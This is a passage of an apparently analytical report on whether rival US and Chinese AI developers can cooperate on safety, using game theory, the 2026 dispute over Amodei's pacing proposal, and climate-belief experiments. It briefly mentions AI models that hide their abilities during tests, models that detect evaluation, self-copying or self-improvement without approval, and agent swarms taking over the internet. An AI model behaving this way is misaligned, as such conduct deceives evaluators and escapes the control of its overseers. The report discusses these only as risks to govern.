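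In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studies this kind of help by comparing cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and with China. According to Hatz's summary of the study, whether such cooperation works depends largely on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

The early locks were simple enough that American officials could explain the idea without revealing anything sensitive about their own weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues note, drawing on Ding. The Americans also needed very little trust, because they did not depend on a Soviet promise and would have lost almost nothing if the Soviets had ignored the designs. In the earlier inequality, s was high and g was close to zero.

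More complex safety technology is harder to share. A general description is not enough, so specialists from both countries have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing details of its weapons. Ding finds that this takes a high degree of trust. A rival may therefore be unable to get help, even if both governments know that it would make them safer.

The same distinction applies to AI. A developer can warn its rivals that models sometimes hide their abilities during tests, and explain how it found out, without handing over a model. It would have to reveal much more to help a rival build a monitoring system into its own software and chips. Some researchers have proposed "permissive action links for AI", and Ding's study suggests that rivals could share them only if the design were simple or trust were high.

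Comparing AI safety methods to warhead locks has limits, because a method that makes an AI more obedient may also make it a better product, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive. Companies do most of the work on advanced AI, and they have to consider their customers and investors. People also disagree more about the dangers of AI than they did about those of a nuclear explosion. A developer that doubts the danger has less reason to help its rival, even if the method is simple.

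### Where interests coincide and conflict

The table sorts these subjects by how far the interests of rival developers in the United States and China seem to coincide.

| Subject | Interests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss of control | Coincide | The damage could reach everyone |
| Keeping AI from criminals and terrorists | Mostly coincide | Attacks cross borders, but governments may want the same abilities for themselves |
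| Protocols and incident reporting | Mostly coincide | They rely on shared knowledge, though a standard can favour one side |
| Methods of verification | Mostly coincide | Both sides need checks they can trust, but inspections may reveal secrets |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Mixed | They reveal dangers, and sometimes also sensitive knowledge |
| Training methods that improve safety and performance | Mixed | The rival gets a safer product and a stronger one |
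| Open-weight release | Mixed | Both fear misuse, but limits would cost open developers more |
| Market access | Mixed | Common standards help everyone, but each side prefers its own |
| Small product failures | Often conflict | Customers may switch to a competitor |
| Advanced chips | Conflict | Export controls are meant to keep one side behind |

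## Do American and Chinese developers misread each other?

A developer has to guess what its rivals believe about safety, and this guess is called a second-order belief. If the guess is wrong, the developer may cut corners on safety to keep up with a rival that would gladly have cooperated.

Many of these guesses come from the race narrative, the public account of AI development as a contest that one country will win.

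### Is there a race?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that the AI race began as a story told mainly in the West. He objects most to the version in which the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of the assumptions he finds behind this version, that AI can speed up AI research and that a country far enough ahead can keep its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks AI might plausibly make such a lead possible one day, but he calls the story that the two countries are racing for it a "dangerous fiction".

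The Wire China reports that American technologists and policymakers have told this story since ChatGPT came out, and considers it misleading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies repeating it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm his view.

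The story of an AI race between the United States and China helps companies that want fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China, though Congress did not enact the ban. Abiri thinks the same reasoning now also holds back regulation in China.

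Chinese officials and companies usually describe their aims in other terms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report to which staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the developer MiniMax contributed, calls for a global safety system centred on the United Nations. It blames a "zero-sum game mindset" for making cooperation harder. But Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led this project too, and a public report about the good of humanity is weak evidence of any company's plans.

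Other evidence, including Alibaba's investment plan and Z.ai's fundraising mentioned earlier, suggests that Chinese developers are competing hard at the frontier. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by only 2.7%.

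None of this shows that China expects a single winner. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion or more, but Anthropic alone has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can copy. Releasing them is an odd way to seek a permanent lead, but it makes sense for a company that is behind and wants customers. Qi quotes JPMorgan, which sees China competing on "cost, openness and distribution" while the United States still leads in capability.

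American and Chinese developers are close commercial competitors, and at least some Chinese companies want to build AGI. The evidence that these companies or their government are racing for a lasting, decisive lead is much weaker.

### How a false belief in a race can make itself true

Suppose an American developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its Chinese rival will cut corners on safety whatever anyone else does. Otherwise, the rival will cooperate as long as it expects the American developer to do the same. The American developer decides not to risk cooperating and cuts its own testing. The rival notices and cuts its testing too.

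Either kind of rival would have responded this way, so the American company's estimate that its rival is uncooperative should stay at 50%. But suppose the company overlooks its own part in what happened and assumes that a cooperative rival would have cut corners only 20% of the time. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, its estimate rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If the same thing happens with the next model, the estimate rises to 96%. The company would then put the chance of cooperation at 4% at most, far below the 50% it needed in the earlier stag hunt. The rival may be drawing the same conclusion about the American company.

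Governments can add to the effect. Abiri describes countries dropping their safety rules because each fears the other will get ahead, which leaves both less safe. A country that uses export controls to try to win a race can also convince the other that the two are racing.

Some people who build AI already describe themselves as trapped in this way. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek who writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year. He writes that if he slowed down, other companies' models would still improve and end his career, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He is describing competition between companies, but the same reasoning can apply to countries.

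Zhang also sees attitudes changing. Chinese technologists used to think their American counterparts shared their utopian hopes and practical interest in business. Now they are furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. If Zhang is right, the race narrative is causing some of the hostility it describes.

### Amodei's call for pacing and chip controls

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want to halt training.

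His plan had three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
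- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as reported in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

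Amodei wanted Washington to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking machines, stop smuggling, and keep Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. If the United States carried out these measures well, he expected them to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". The quotation comes from Global Times, as cited in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but it fits the other accounts of Amodei's essay.

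Amodei already held this position in January, when he compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). His main fear is that an authoritarian government with the best AI could gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more thoroughly, as he explained in a post covered by NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*.

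Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Their short replies support pacing, but not necessarily the measures against China.

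On 14 September, President Donald Trump rejected the demands for a slowdown, calling them part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports.

### How China replied

The next day, a Global Times editorial dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of measures to contain China. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to work together.

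China Daily, another state-owned newspaper, accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Its editorial writers compared the three companies to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. But they also wrote that "China and the US should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and they welcomed the planned talks between the two governments.

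Later Global Times articles focused on money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became known. One analyst thought the call for a slowdown would let the company present weaker growth as "responsible leadership". Others expected that strict tests and audits would hurt small companies more than the leaders, which can afford them. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that all the companies want others to slow down and that none would really do so itself.

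Liu's blog post appeared on 13 September, the day after the essay, though it does not seem to be a direct reply. He wrote that everyone should have access to the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but found overwhelming support for the post in China's online technology communities. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

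Liu and Amodei both fear that the wrong side might control the most powerful AI, and each gives this as a reason to keep building it himself.

Meanwhile, Chinese officials were issuing similar warnings. Framework 3.0, the government-backed list of AI risks, came out two days after Amodei's essay and also warned of recursive self-improvement. A document of that size was probably in preparation before the essay was published. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. He cited American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

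### The Hong Kong forum

The dispute continued into December. On 3 December, Kanchwala published *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a report on a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology based on a South China Morning Post account.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, told the forum that "development is paramount". He did not think regulators should hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. He pointed to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules.

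Both men nevertheless supported safety measures. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted the United States and China to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents countries must report, so that they could use the notification channel their governments had announced in September. Gao added that cooperation would speed up progress in AI, while conflict would hurt both countries.

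These proposals are closer to Amodei's than the dispute suggests. He had asked for evaluators who report incidents and compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, much as Gong looked to aviation. In November he proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which overlaps with Gao's restriction on systems that rewrite their own goals. They still disagree about whether to slow the most advanced AI in general or restrict only particular dangerous systems. But a developer that heard only that China had rejected a slowdown would miss a good deal of common ground.

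The speakers did not represent DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Their views may influence the government, but they are weak evidence of what those companies would accept.

### Distillation and export controls

The two sides also have specific complaints about each other. KPBS reports that a few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Claude and GPT. According to NDTV, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to develop Kimi K3. He also alleged that the company built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

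Kratsios accepts ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and faster models. He objects to doing it secretly and on an industrial scale to take a competitor's technology. Amodei thinks distillation also weakens export controls, because it needs much less computing power than training a model from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

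China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. It also made a separate defence of distillation, saying that many AI companies use it. The ministry added that the United States was trying to monopolise the AI industry.

Amodei defends export controls as a way to keep an authoritarian state from gaining a dangerous military advantage, while Chinese critics see them as an attempt to hold back a competitor. China Daily's writers argue that the United States is turning to restrictions on software because its controls on chips have failed. The World Internet Conference's report also questions whether such controls work, and says they may damage the technological position of countries that impose them.

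Each complaint makes the other harder to resolve. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips has more reason to distil American models, and each new accusation of distillation strengthens the American case for chip controls. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the American broadcaster NPR that the two countries each want to keep the other from gaining a "tech chokepoint over them". She said it is unclear to Beijing what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

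Both complaints may be accurate rather than misunderstandings. Moonshot may have copied Fable, and the United States does restrict chips to stay ahead. If so, each side has good reason to trust the other less, and explaining their motives better would not help much.

### Conflict and suspicion

The critics in China were partly right about the essay, since Amodei wanted a larger American lead and his measures would hurt Chinese developers. In the terms used earlier, he openly cares about relative gains. Whether that concern is warranted depends on how decisive a lead would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks why a small advantage in AI models would outweigh manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. He also doubts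 that the United States would necessarily control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator interviewed by Global Times, thinks Amodei contradicts himself by seeking both to cooperate with China and to contain it. The two aims are logically compatible, since a larger lead could give the United States more room to slow down, as Aschenbrenner argued. But pursuing both gives Chinese developers little reason to take part. They would have to slow down while American policy widened the gap, so they would gain less from mutual cooperation than their American rivals would.

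The critics are less convincing when they treat safety as a pretext. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and the Chinese government itself lists the main danger that Amodei describes. The timing of the share sale is a fair reason for suspicion, but Amodei can fear an AI catastrophe and still want his company to do well.

Global Times also argues that a company that truly wanted to slow down would do so itself, whereas Anthropic had kept building and buying computing power. But if the developers are in a stag hunt, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, because a careless rival would overtake it. Ma's description instead fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. In either situation, a company would call for a joint slowdown and keep going in the meantime.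 The difference would appear only once its rivals had slowed down and it had to choose whether to follow.

The critics also make the American side look more united than it is. Trump rejected the slowdown, and the former White House AI official David Sacks called it an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Qi's experts can reply that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to stay ahead of China. That is true of Amodei and Trump, but they still disagree about whether developers should slow down, and a Chinese developer deciding how to respond needs to know this.

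Zhang thinks analysts in Beijing often miss such disputes. They study balance sheets and opinion polls for evidence of a coordinated plot against China, and overlook how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained to a Chinese man who works closely with AI researchers that Amodei favours democracy and expects AI to bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The man found this almost too simple to be the whole explanation. This exchange is only an anecdote, but it shows how two people could know the same facts about Amodei and disagree about his motives.

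American readers can misjudge China too. The Chinese government was publishing its own warnings about AI risks the week Amodei's essay was attacked, so it would be wrong to take the attacks as proof that the government ignores those risks. But the fear that China would not slow down has some basis. According to Qi, Amodei described this possibility to CBS News as the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, and Gao and Gong later rejected a general slowdown.

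The most likely mistake in this case therefore seems to be overestimating how much the two sides' interests conflict. Both sides fear recursive self-improvement and want incident reporting, yet much of the public argument was about whose lead the other side was trying to protect. Amodei's framing of his proposal probably made this worse. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a grave danger. He suggests starting with what everyone stands to lose, even if Amodei is right about the threat. He also cites a study that found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though the study did not cover political leaders.

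### What would show a misreading

An angry newspaper article is poor evidence of what a developer believes. Most of the Chinese critics are officials, journalists, analysts or academics, and Liu is the only one who works for a direct rival of Anthropic. Even he cut short a thought about communism in his post because he worried about censors. Public statements may reflect what people can safely say, or what they want the other side to hear before a negotiation.

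To show that two developers misread each other, researchers would have to compare what each side wants with what the other side thinks it wants. They could ask staff at Anthropic and DeepSeek whether they would accept a three-month delay to their next model if the other company did too, and what share of the other company's staff they think would say yes. If 70% of staff at each company said yes, but staff at each guessed that only 30% at the other would, both sides would be underestimating the other's willingness by 40 percentage points. The same guesses would be accurate if only 30% said yes.

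The surveys by AI Impacts and Field cover only the respondents' own views, which are half of this comparison, and we lack good evidence of even those views among the staff of Chinese AI companies. A survey would also have to reach the executives who decide when to release a model, since they may trust rival companies less than their own engineers do.

An experiment could test whether people judge a proposal by who made it, as they did with the Soviet plan for reducing nuclear arms. Researchers could show Chinese engineers the plan for embedded evaluators and tell half that it came from Anthropic and half that it came from a Chinese laboratory. They could run the same test on American engineers with Gong's plan for incident reporting. If support depended heavily on the name, distrust of the source would explain part of the opposition. Respondents might still have a good reason to care who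 made the proposal, such as the company's past behavior.

Comparing predictions with what happened is another way to check for misreadings. Ma predicted in September that no company would really slow down. By the time of the Hong Kong forum, Amodei and Altman had both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had hurt his company's competitive position. Ma has no particular reason to take their word for it. If the embedded evaluators confirmed the slowdown and published how they had checked it, he would have better evidence that he had misjudged Amodei and Altman.

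## Does correcting a belief lead to cooperation?

Suppose that staff at Anthropic and DeepSeek turned out to be much more willing to delay a model than either company thought. Telling both companies so would correct a mistake, but they might still not cooperate. It depends on which belief changes:

- **A belief about the world.** A developer learns that an accident would cost more than it thought.
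- **A second-order belief.** A developer learns that its rival worries about accidents too.
- **Common knowledge.** Both developers learn this openly, so that neither has to wonder what the other has heard.

### What each correction changes

Correcting a belief about the world changes the payoffs a developer expects. In the earlier example, a developer that raises its estimate of the accident cost from 1 to 2.5 moves from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if it trusts its rival enough.

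Correcting a second-order belief can supply that trust. At an accident cost of 2.5, raising p, the probability that the rival cooperates, from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the better choice although no payoff changes:

| p | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Defect |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | Cooperate |

The correction leads to cooperation because it raises p from 0.4 to 0.6, past the trust threshold of 0.5. A developer whose p rose by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.4, would still defect. An accurate survey could also lower p by showing that the rival cares less than the developer had hoped.

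A rival that worries about accidents may not cooperate, because it also needs to trust the developer. If a developer is 90% sure that its rival worries, but thinks a worried rival would trust it only half the time, p is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is still too low.

Common knowledge removes this doubt. Suppose a consultant privately tells an American developer that its Chinese rival is worried, and privately tells the Chinese developer the same about the American one. Each knows that the other worries, but the American developer does not know what its rival has heard. If it sees only a 40% chance that the Chinese developer knows about its worries, and expects an uninformed rival to defect, its p is at most 0.4 and it defects. The Chinese developer may reason the same way. If the consultant had told them both in the same room, neither would have had this doubt.

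Private confirmations may not be enough for two sides to coordinate. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that if every message has a small chance of getting lost, two perfectly rational players may fail to coordinate no matter how many confirmations they exchange, because the last sender never knows whether its message arrived. Real people usually need less certainty, but the result helps explain why negotiators make joint announcements.

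Askell and colleagues want to spread accurate information about what people already believe, so that each party knows what to expect from the others. They warn that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since AI companies may come to care only about profit if everyone treats them as though they already do.

Even common knowledge of a shared worry does not guarantee cooperation. Mutual defection is stable in a stag hunt even when both players know all the payoffs, so the developers also have to expect each other to cooperate. A joint promise to run a particular test before every release gives them more reason to expect this than a joint statement that AI is dangerous does.

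Developers may also need to agree on what happens if one of them breaks a promise to cooperate. Torges discusses a similar problem in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, where two AI systems are bargaining and one thinks its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. A developer's threat to stop cooperating after a betrayal won't deter a rival that doesn't believe it.

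### Experiments on climate change

The closest experiments are on climate change, another problem where each party pays for its own efforts and everyone shares the benefits. People often underestimate how many others want action. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most people privately hold a view but think that most others do not.

Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, ran six surveys in the United States and China between 2014 and 2016. People in both countries underestimated how many people in either country believed in climate change. They also tended to assume that others agreed with them. For example, 64% of Americans expected their country to keep its side of a 2014 climate accord with China. When asked how many Americans expected this, those who did guessed 59%, while those who doubted it guessed 40%.

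Experts were biased too. Congressional staff underestimated public support for regulating carbon dioxide, although their job gives them good reason to know what voters think. Scholars of international relations also based their guesses about the public partly on their own views. Executives at AI companies may know more about their rivals than the public does, but these results give little reason to assume that they guess accurately.

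Mildenberger and Tingley then tested a correction. In a survey of 2,073 Americans, they told a randomly chosen group that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening, a figure from their own Chinese survey. This raised support for the accord by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance.

They attribute nearly 40% of the effect to a change in respondents' guesses about how many Chinese people expected China to comply. But they estimate this part at 0.09 points, which is only about a quarter of 0.35. The estimate also assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both these guesses and support for the accord.

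This experiment resembles the AI case in that it corrected beliefs about a rival country and measured support for an agreement with it. But people give up nothing by supporting an agreement in a survey.

In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked 6,000 American adults to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, and carried out a few of the choices, picked at random. Before deciding, one group learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming. Another learned that 79% think people should try (the average guess was 61%). A control group learned neither.

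The first group gave $12 (about 5%) more than the control group, and the second gave $16 (about 6%) more. The increase came mainly from people who had guessed too low, as one would expect if the correction caused it. People who doubted human-caused climate change responded most. Learning what others did reduced the gap between doubters' donations and other people's by 27%.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues showed half of 2,801 Germans a page of poll results in September 2021. The page reported, for example, that 84% of Germans thought their government did too little for the climate. Two weeks later, those who had seen the page estimated public support for climate policies about 2 to 3 percentage points higher than those who had not. Among people whose initial guesses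 were lowest, the estimate of support for a carbon tax rose by about 8 points.

But the page did not change people's own beliefs, which policies they supported or whether they planned to fly less. It made some policies seem slightly more likely to pass, but this effect was gone two weeks later. One reason may be that there was little to correct, since the average German did not underestimate support for most of these policies. For example, Germans guessed that 33% of their compatriots wanted to ban new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, when only 28% did.

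*What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries and found that telling people how many others believed in human-caused climate change was largely ineffective. It made them slightly more willing to speak up, but even this effect was not clearly different from zero.

Correcting a second-order belief therefore seems to help most when people are mistaken and must decide immediately. The German results also suggest that one message may be too weak. In the payoff example, a developer with an estimate of 0.4 would cooperate only if that estimate rose by more than 10 percentage points. A rise of 2 or 3 points would matter only for a developer already close to the threshold.

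People in the experiments may also have changed their behaviour to conform, and conformity might not affect a company much. Barnfield and colleagues describe three ways in which learning that others care could change behaviour. It could free people to express a view they were hiding, convince them that acting is worthwhile because others will act too, or persuade them that the problem is real. A researcher at an AI company might speak up after learning that others share their view, but a company deciding whether to delay a model mainly needs to be convinced that others will act too. The company also risks far more than someone giving $16 to charity, because it could lose its market to a competitor that doesn't delay.

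No comparable experiment seems to have corrected what AI developers believe about their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose race game is described earlier in this report, found that falling behind leads to less safe choices. If developers behave similarly, learning that a rival cares about safety may have less effect on a company that is behind than on one that is ahead.

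### How scientists argued against missile defence

Supporters of dialogue between scientists often point to the Cold War. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing defences against nuclear missiles. Such defences can speed up an arms race, because if one country can shoot down some incoming missiles, its rival may build more to make sure that enough get through. A good defence might also tempt a country to strike first, since it would then have to stop only the few missiles its rival had left.

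The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a community of American scientists and strategists developed these ideas and won over their own government. The community also explained the ideas to Soviet scientists, partly at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides discussed nuclear weapons. But when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin argued for the right to build defences. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended areas with 100 interceptors per area.

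If Adler is right, the scientists corrected a belief about how missile defence would affect the arms race. They also explained to each side how the other might respond, and the treaty then made the shared view common knowledge. Neither country had to become friendlier for this to work.

It is hard to tell how much the scientists mattered, because both governments had other reasons to sign:

- The defences were expensive and might not have worked. In 1969 the US Senate split evenly over whether to fund the American system.
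- Soviet leaders may have feared that the United States would build a better defence than theirs. They could have wanted a treaty to stop it, whatever they thought of the theory.
- Both countries could check compliance with satellites, so the treaty required less trust than an agreement on something easier to hide.

The change in thinking also appears to have had limits when it came to offensive weapons. Both countries went on to fit their missiles with several warheads each, although arms control experts had warned that this would make the arms race worse.

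The scientists' arguments probably made the treaty easier to reach, if only by giving officials on both sides a common way to describe the problem. The case does not show that the arguments would have been enough if missile defences had been cheap and effective. Cooperation on safety testing is different because a developer saves money and time by skipping the tests.

### Scientific dialogues on AI

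Several current efforts try to build the same kind of shared understanding about AI.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. They met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing they proposed red lines that no AI should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Most signatories were academics, and the heads of the leading American developers did not sign.

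The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on AI risks. More than 100 independent experts contribute to it, with advisers from around 30 countries. It does not recommend policies, so its main use is to correct beliefs about the world. Governments with very different politics can refer to the same summary of the evidence.

Singapore has brought developers more directly into the discussion. In May 2026 it hosted a scientific meeting that led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. The document has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. No contributor is listed as affiliated with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent, xAI or Mistral.

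The contributors agreed on some sensitive subjects, such as how to test models that can detect when they are being tested. This makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to claim that the other side does not recognise the problem. But the people who decide when to release a model may not learn what researchers know about each other, and contributing to a report does not commit the contributors' employers to anything.

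Agreeing on research priorities was relatively easy because, as the contributors say, much of this research can be shared with little or no loss of competitive advantage. The agreement is therefore little evidence of whether a company would accept a delay that put it at a disadvantage. The contributors also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Better information about the risks does not by itself provide those incentives.

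There is no clear evidence that any of these efforts has changed a developer's conduct. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory may be the most promising case. Zhou Bowen of the laboratory sits on the Singapore meeting's steering committee, and the laboratory's 2025 tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception cover dangers similar to those in the Beijing red lines. But American laboratories were already running similar tests, so the Chinese researchers could have got the idea from published work. To show that a meeting had an effect, someone would need evidence that a company changed its plans afterwards and would not have done so otherwise.

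### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Accurate information can also do harm. The best-known example comes from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers race to build the first very powerful AI.

Luck determines each developer's capability, and each developer chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

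The model compares three states of information. The version with two developers is enough to show how they work.

**No developer knows any capability, not even its own.** Both developers choose the same safety level S, and each has an even chance of winning. Capabilities range from 0 to m. If a developer lowers its safety by a tiny amount t, its chance of winning rises by t/m. Winning instead of losing is worth eS, so it gains eSt/m. But its chance of disaster rises by t in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses t/2. The gain equals the loss at S = m/(2e). If that is more than 1, both developers choose full safety.

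When each developer knows only its own capability, a developer with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1+e), as long as m is no larger than 1+e. More capable developers therefore choose higher safety levels.

**Both developers know both capabilities.** Let L be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety S, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than S − L. Its payoff would then be almost S − L, compared with (1−e)S if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if S is above L/e, so the leader keeps its safety at L/e, or at 1 if L is at least e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

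The table gives the average risk of disaster with full enmity, e = 1. Capability matters more relative to safety cuts as m rises.

| Range of capability, m | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Developers are safest here when they don't know how close the race is, because neither can tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. Once both know that the race is close, they also know that a small cut could decide it. Learning that one developer has a large lead makes that developer safer, but this doesn't happen often enough to offset the added risk in close races.

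Real companies know a good deal about their own models, so the last two columns are the most relevant to them. The difference between these columns is small at full enmity and can reverse when enmity is lower. At e = 0.5 and m = 1, the risk is about 56% if each developer knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about information therefore does not mean developers should always hide their capabilities from each other. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later revised the analysis and also concluded that such information can raise or lower the danger, depending on the race.

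The model concerns information about capabilities, which differs from information about what a rival wants. If a developer learns that its rival would do less harm after winning than it feared, enmity falls and the race becomes safer. When both developers know that the lead is 0.3, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. A developer might therefore do more good by publishing its safety tests and its plans for sharing the benefits of AI than by announcing how close it is to its rival.

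Some ignorance can also help negotiators. Torges argues that AI developers may find it easier to agree now than later because they do not yet know who would gain most from a particular arrangement. Someone who knows which terms favour their side has more reason to hold out for them. Two companies might accept the same limit on recursive self-improvement today, but argue over it if one of them later learns that the limit would make it lose the lead.

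### Why warnings can fail

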